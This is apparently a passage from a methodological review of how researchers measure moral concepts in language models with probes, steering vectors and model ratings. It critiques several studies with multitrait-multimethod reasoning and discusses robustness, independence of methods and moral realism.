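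The smaller correlations in this study are quite uncertain. The 68 sentences in each set describe only 17 acts, so each set has about 17 independent data points for moral value. With 17 cases, the 95 percent interval is about .38 to .90 for a correlation of .73, and −.23 to .67 for a correlation of .28. The confusion is therefore clear in Qwen2.5 7B, but less clear in a model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, where the correlation was .28.

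The researchers also scored the sentences with difference-of-means vectors. In Qwen2.5 7B, moral and grammar scores correlated at .75 in the layer where the correlation was highest. The correlation between moral and price scores changed from .37 at layer 9 to −.80 at layer 17. The −.80 is also a failure of discrimination, because the moral score largely predicts the price score. Researchers who looked only for high positive correlations would miss it.

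Some of this overlap may come from the texts used to build the morality vector. The listed examples of good acts are mostly rescues and personal sacrifices, while the listed bad acts involve a nuclear device, a swarm of nanobots and an engineered virus. The vector could therefore partly track technology or the scale of events. Its scores correlated with human moral ratings of 464 other scenarios but not with unrelated qualities such as the size of animals. These results make a purely topical explanation unlikely, but they don't rule out that the vector tracks both morality and topic.

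### What removing the morality vector repaired

The researchers then tested whether the morality vector affected the other ratings. They used the double subtraction described in the section on steering, which reverses the moral component instead of removing it. In Qwen2.5 7B, this lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ratings from .92 to .68 on the 464 scenarios. It also raised the correlation between price ratings and actual prices from .20 to .55 at the best layer. Grammar ratings improved too, though the effect varied between layers. Results were similar in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B, and ratings of unrelated qualities did not change consistently.

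This is good evidence that moral content interferes with the other ratings, but reversing a component is an odd way to repair them. Suppose a price rating is

*p* + *bm*

where *p* is the model's estimate of the price, *m* is the moral value of the act, and the two are unrelated and equally variable. Removing the moral influence leaves *p*. Reversing it gives *p* − *bm*, which correlates with *p* exactly as much as the original rating did, at 1/√(1 + *b*²). A complete reversal would therefore not improve accuracy at all.

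The improvement suggests that the intervention reversed only part of the moral influence, and that the reversed part canceled the rest. If so, how well the repair works depends on how much of the influence passes through the chosen layer and direction, which could explain why the results varied between layers. The correlation between price and moral ratings after the intervention would show whether the influence had disappeared or changed sign, but the researchers report only accuracy.

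Another weakness in the effect table is that reversing the economic vector did not consistently change price ratings, so that vector had no clear effect on its own trait. The researchers suggest that the ratings were already too inaccurate to get much worse.

This study would need the least work of the four to produce multitrait-multimethod matrices. For several open models, every sentence in the grammar set already has a moral score and a grammar score from ratings, and the same two scores from vectors. Correlating these four scores would fill every block of the matrix except reliability. The price set would give a second matrix in the same way.

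### Rules and consequences

*Rule vs. Consequence* reports the clearest separation between traits, but much of it follows from the study's design. The two traits are whether a question asks about an act in terms of a rule or its consequences, and whether the correct verdict is that the act is acceptable. The 720 training questions are split evenly among the four combinations, so the traits are uncorrelated in the training set.

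One probe gave a direction for framing, and another gave a direction for the verdict. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each direction's scores correlated above .85 with its own label and below .06 with the other label. The correlation between the two sets of scores was between −.03 and .03.

At least for Qwen2.5-7B, these correlations come from the questions used to train the probes. The model's hidden states contain 3,584 numbers, so a linear probe can usually fit any labeling of 720 questions perfectly, even random labels. The design makes the two labels independent, so a probe that reproduces its own label perfectly must have zero correlation with the other. The reported pattern could therefore appear even if the model represented neither trait.

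Held-out questions are a better test, and both probes classified all 240 correctly. But classifiers based only on word counts also identified the framing perfectly. The perfect score for verdicts is surprising because the model's own answers were right only 61 percent of the time. The wording of the questions may have revealed the verdict. When the researcher left one data source out of training, the framing probe scored between 90 and 100 percent on three of the four sources. It scored only 52 percent on the fourth, where both kinds of question begin with the same words. A keyword search also beat this probe on rewritten questions, as described in the first section.

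Steering did not separate framing from verdict. On questions about rules where the act was acceptable, the framing direction affected the verdict more than the verdict direction did, raising the log ratio of positive to negative answers by 2.0 compared with 1.1. Even the sign of the framing direction's effect is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives −1.1 at the same layer and strength. The study measured the effect of steering on verdicts, but not on the model's framing. Removing either direction had no selective effect.

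### The blocks filled so far

Results from two other groups fit into parts of the matrix. Reblitz-Richardson's angles between six moral probes are a form of same-method overlap. Liga and colleagues used controls to test whether model components and features separate moral from non-moral norms. The table below covers the four studies in this section, with effects and distances included as partial substitutes for correlations.

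| Study | Reliability | Same-trait agreement | Same-method overlap | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* | Empty | Vectors with human labels; vector and feature steering with questionnaire scores | Distances between posts about different foundations | Empty, except for the care–authority test |
| Hu and colleagues | Empty | Vectors with a probe from the same examples; probes across languages | Partial: confusion between the probe's classes | Effects of each vector on the probe's other classes |
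| *Value Entanglement* | Empty | Ratings with human ratings or actual prices; vector scores with outside standards | Ratings with ratings; vector scores with vector scores | Ratings of one trait with outside standards for another; cross-trait effects of the morality vector |
| *Rule vs.Consequence* | Empty | Probe scores with their own labels | Framing scores with verdict scores | Probe scores with the other label |

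## What agreement between methods would show about a moral concept

If researchers filled in the missing blocks and the matrix passed all of Campbell and Fiske's criteria, several methods would agree about care and distinguish it from fairness and sanctity. The obvious explanation would be that the model has a concept of care and every method detects it. The strength of that explanation would depend on the evidence that the methods don't all produce the same error.

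### The argument from independent methods

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, the philosopher of science Wimsatt (1981) calculates the probability that several methods all mislead at once. If each of *n* methods misleads with probability *p*, and their failures are independent, that probability is *p*ⁿ. For three methods that each mislead one time in five, it is 0.2³ = 0.008.

The strength of the evidence from agreement also depends on how accurate the methods are. Suppose a method gives a positive result for a distinct concept of care 80 percent of the time when the model has one and 20 percent when it doesn't. A positive result multiplies the odds that the model has the concept by .80/.20 = 4. A positive result from an independent, equally accurate method multiplies them by 4 again. Starting from even odds, the probability that the model has the concept rises to 80 percent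 after the first result and 94 percent after the second.

Now suppose both methods react to upsetting words, so that when the model has no concept of care, either both are wrong or neither is. Two positive results then have a probability of .64 if the concept exists and .20 if it doesn't. The ratio is 3.2, and the probability that the concept exists is 76 percent, slightly lower than after one result. The second positive result adds no support for the concept because, if the concept doesn't exist, the shared error guarantees that the methods agree.

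Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016) argue in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena* that methods count as independent when they share no systematic errors or biases. Methods that use different equipment can still share them. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, describe how biologists in the 1950s and 1960s saw a new structure, the mesosome, in bacteria through both light and electron microscopes. Most later concluded that it was an artifact. The observations had relied on the same technique for preparing the samples.

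When several lines of evidence depend on the same step, their agreement supports a conclusion less strongly, but the conclusion can still be true. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty presented six kinds of evidence that DNA could transfer inherited traits between bacteria. Critics reasonably objected that all six came from the same purified substance, which might have contained traces of protein, but the conclusion was correct.

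Kuorikoski and Marchionni argue that agreement between imperfect methods can support a claim, because support comes in degrees. For example, five independent methods that each multiply the odds of a claim by only 1.5 together multiply them by 7.6. Their argument is a reply to Hudson, who holds that a reliable method makes other methods unnecessary and that combining bad methods achieves nothing.

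More seriously, researchers often can't tell whether methods are independent. Stegenga and Menon consider independence a demanding requirement, while Kuorikoski and Marchionni think researchers can investigate it case by case. To test it for a moral concept such as care, researchers could select sentences that people rate as involving the same amount of care. If a probe's scores and the model's ratings have only care in common, they should be nearly uncorrelated across these sentences. A clear correlation would suggest that some nuisance factor affects both, although it could also mean that the model's concept of care differs from people's.

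### What the methods share

All the methods in a matrix examine the same model using the same sentences. Whether this is a problem depends on the conclusion being drawn. Kuorikoski and Marchionni give the example of two brain-imaging techniques, one that tracks blood oxygen and one that tracks the currents produced by neurons. The techniques are fairly independent as evidence that a brain area is active, but not as evidence of what the area does, because both then rely on the same assumptions about where mental functions are located.

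Similarly, a model may have learned from its training text to treat wrongness and distress as the same thing. Every accurate method should then find that the model doesn't distinguish them. This would be a fact about the model, not a measurement error, but researchers would be wrong to take it as evidence about wrongness itself.

Training text can also connect methods that look separate. Freiesleben (2026) warns in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that models may have seen published psychological tests during training. If a model was trained on the ETHICS scenarios with their labels, its ratings may partly repeat the labels that researchers used to train the probe. Another possible link is the item writer, because language models wrote the scenarios in two of the four studies in the previous section and may have relied on the same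 stereotypes of care that the tested model learned.

The following table orders pairs of methods roughly from most to least shared, leaving out the model and test sentences, which every pair shares.

| Pair | What else they share | What agreement makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| One probe trained with two random seeds | Texts, labels and calculation | Random error |
| Probe and difference of means from the same texts | Texts and labels | A quirk of the calculation |
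| Probe and an SAE feature chosen to resemble it | The probe's labels, through the choice | A direction found only in the labeled texts |
| Probe and reading vector from different writers' texts | A linear reading of hidden states | Peculiarities of one writer's texts |
| Probe and the effects of a separately built steering vector | Hidden states | A direction that has no influence on answers |
| Probe and the model's ratings | Possibly labels seen in training | Errors in the probe's own texts |
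| Probe and the model's conduct | Possibly the same labels | Biases in how the model answers rating questions |

The strongest evidence comes from agreement between a probe and the model's ratings or conduct, as long as different people wrote the probe's training texts and the test sentences.

This order is only a rough guide, because similar methods can sometimes rule out an important alternative. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* gives the example of Robert Brown, who saw pollen grains jiggling in water in 1827. He repeated the experiment with other pollens and then with powdered minerals. The experiments were nearly identical, but the results with minerals ruled out the idea that a vital force in living matter caused the motion. Schupbach argues that a new method adds support when it can rule out an explanation that earlier methods left open.

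The most useful method to add to a matrix of moral concepts depends on which alternative explanation is still plausible. If the probe may be detecting loaded words, a second probe trained on mildly worded sentences could be more informative than ratings influenced by the same words.

### Four conclusions from a passed matrix

Passing the test comes close to showing that the model has a stable distinction, provided that it passes again when researchers repeat the whole procedure with new materials.

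Saying that the model *represents* care requires more. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about it, the system can use that information, using it enables behavior that withstands small changes in circumstances, and the state helps cause that behavior.

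Carrying information is the easiest condition to meet. On a balanced set of sentences, a probe that identifies care correctly 90 percent of the time carries about 0.53 of a possible 1 bit of information about it. A distress detector that happens to match care in 80 percent of the sentences still carries 0.28 bits. The conditions about use and behavior require steering and conduct tests. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) likewise argue that internal methods are too fragile without demanding tests of behavior in many contexts.

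A matrix containing only moral foundations can't show that a distinction is moral and not merely evaluative. Its care measure might respond to anything good that happens to a vulnerable person, and its sanctity measure to anything unpleasant involving food or sex. The matrix would also need traits such as prudence, etiquette and good luck, with sentences that separate them from morality.

Showing that the distinction matches what people call good requires human ratings of the same sentences, including those people disagree about, from a stated population. Clear cases, such as the kidney donation and the attack on a crowd in *Value Entanglement*, make a match too easy. Researchers would also need to compare reasons, since people can reach the same verdict for different reasons.

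No multitrait-multimethod matrix can establish by itself that a model's moral distinction matches what is good. The labels, human ratings and training text all come from people's moral judgments, so a mistake that people share would affect all of them.

If a model were trained only on medical books from 1800, a probe for "helpful treatment", the model's ratings and its advice might all indicate that bloodletting helps with fevers. Doctors of the time would have agreed. The matrix could meet every criterion, but it would show what doctors believed rather than which treatments cured patients.

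### How realists and anti-realists would read a pass

Moral realists hold that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. Some realists also think that people can learn moral facts from experience, as doctors learned from their patients that bloodletting did more harm than good. On this view, human writing contains evidence about what is good, and a model trained on enough of it might pick up some of that evidence.

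Such a realist could reasonably treat a pass as weak support for the claim that the model has learned something about goodness. But most of that support would come from the assumption that people's moral beliefs tend to follow the moral facts, which the matrix doesn't test. If people would have written the same texts whatever the moral facts were, the matrix would have come out the same, and a pass would give the realist no evidence about goodness.

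Wimsatt treats detection by several independent means as a criterion of reality. Seventeenth-century philosophers thought that shape belonged to objects themselves while color depended on the observer, and Wimsatt points out that people can both see and feel shape but can only see color. By this criterion, passing a multitrait-multimethod test is evidence that a distinction belongs to the model and not just to the probe. It does not provide similar evidence about goodness itself, because every method depends on human moral judgment. Stegenga and Menon are more cautious in general, and see a wide gap between showing that agreement makes something more probable and showing that we should be realists about it.

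Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of the kind realists believe in, but they would interpret a pass in different ways:

- Someone who thinks moral statements express attitudes would say that the model has learned a pattern in people's attitudes. Whether to share those attitudes would remain an open question.
- Someone who thinks all moral claims are false might compare goodness to witchcraft. A model can learn which characters in folktales are witches, and several methods can agree on them, although there are no witches.
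- A relativist who defines "good" as what a community approves of could go further. For this relativist, matching the community's judgments *is* matching what is good for that community.

Researchers can use the matrix without settling this dispute. The other three conclusions concern the model and its relation to human judgments, and realists and anti-realists can accept the same evidence for them.

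### What a failure would show

A failed matrix is also ambiguous. If care and fairness fail the strict criterion, the method may be bad, the researchers may have chosen traits or sentences badly, or the model may not separate the concepts. Freiesleben relates this to the Duhem–Quine problem. A prediction always depends on several assumptions, so its failure doesn't show which of them is false.

| Explanation | Further test | Result that would support it |
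|---|---|---|
| Bad method | Use it to measure traits with trusted standards, such as grammar or price | It fails on those too |
| Badly chosen traits or sentences | Have people rate the same sentences for both traits | People's ratings overlap as much as the model's scores |
| No separation in the model | Use the same methods and sentences on other models | Other models pass |

No single row is decisive. A method can work for grammar and still fail for care, perhaps because its training texts about care were poor. People may also distinguish two traits that are each too broad, such as a "care" trait that includes both kindness to strangers and loyalty to family. Researchers could divide such a trait and test whether the methods agree on each part.

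In *Value Entanglement*, Qwen2.5 7B confused price with moral value, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Both models answered questions about the same sentences, so the sentences alone can't explain the failure. Qwen2.5 7B may still represent price accurately but fail to use that information in its ratings. To check this, researchers could train a probe on separate texts in which price and moral value are unrelated, then test whether it recovers the prices.

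Freiesleben recommends suspecting the measurements first, because benchmark design for language models is still immature. This seems right for moral concepts too, so researchers should conclude that a model doesn't separate care from fairness only after several reliable methods have failed to separate them on sentences where people can.

The way researchers combine results could hide a real distinction. Wimsatt describes how scientists sharpened satellite pictures of Mars by combining many images, which strengthened whatever stayed still and removed random noise. The process also removed Mars's moon Deimos, because it was moving. Scientists knew Deimos was there and adjusted the program to find it. Similarly, averaging a model's scores over several personas could erase a moral distinction that changes from one persona to another.

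### A wider network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl called the set of relations behind a construct's predictions a *nomological network*. The matrix tests only predictions about which measures should agree most, but a network can also predict how a score should respond to particular changes.

Researchers might predict that the care score depends on how much someone suffers and whether that person consented, but not on the narrator's mood. They could also predict that steering the model along the care direction makes its advice more protective of vulnerable people.

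Such predictions can expose errors that a matrix misses. For example, a care probe and a feature chosen to resemble it may pass the matrix test because both respond to hospitals. But they would give similar scores to an operation the patient agreed to and one the patient refused, which a measure of care should distinguish.

Freiesleben argues that researchers should design the network before the tests and start from established theories of human psychology, so that words such as "reasoning" or "morality" keep roughly their usual meaning. In Freiesleben's example of a human theory, reasoning should correlate with working memory but be largely unrelated to emotional intelligence. Some studies suggest that language models reason well despite poor working memory, so the human network may need changes. A practical advantage of studying models is that researchers can give them far more tests than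 they could give a person.

Psychologists disagree about what a moral network should contain, which is its main weakness. For example, Moral Foundations Theory and the theory of dyadic morality predict different relations between sanctity and harm. Researchers can also defend almost any measure by changing the network after a prediction fails, so they should commit to their predictions in advance. The approach is hard to apply even to human traits. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with such networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

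### Are traits causes or convenient summaries?

The psychologist Denny Borsboom objects that no set of correlations is enough to show that a test measures an attribute. In his account, which Freiesleben discusses, the attribute must also exist, and differences in it must cause differences in the scores. "Care" might instead be a convenient summary, like a cost-of-living index, which reflects rent and food prices but doesn't cause them to rise. A model might have separate mechanisms for children, patients and animals, with no general concept of care underlying them.

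Freiesleben replies that if a trait causes the scores, the scores should correlate, so finding correlations is at least a necessary test. If no trait causes them, a summary of the scores can still help people describe and predict what a model does. Freiesleben also notes that the internal mechanisms researchers have identified so far are mostly narrow, such as those for the Golden Gate Bridge or for addition, so there is little reason to assume a single cause behind something as broad as morality.

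Researchers can intervene on a model to investigate whether care is a single mechanism or a summary of several, which they can rarely do with people. If they can change how a model treats animals without affecting how it treats children or patients, care is probably at least partly a summary. If all three change together, the result is less clear, because one steering vector can combine several mechanisms, and different vectors can have the same effect.

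If care is a summary of several mechanisms, two methods could still agree because both measure the same mechanisms, and their scores could still predict the model's behavior on similar sentences. But researchers would have less reason to expect that editing one direction would control everything they call care, or that the mechanisms would keep occurring together in unfamiliar situations.
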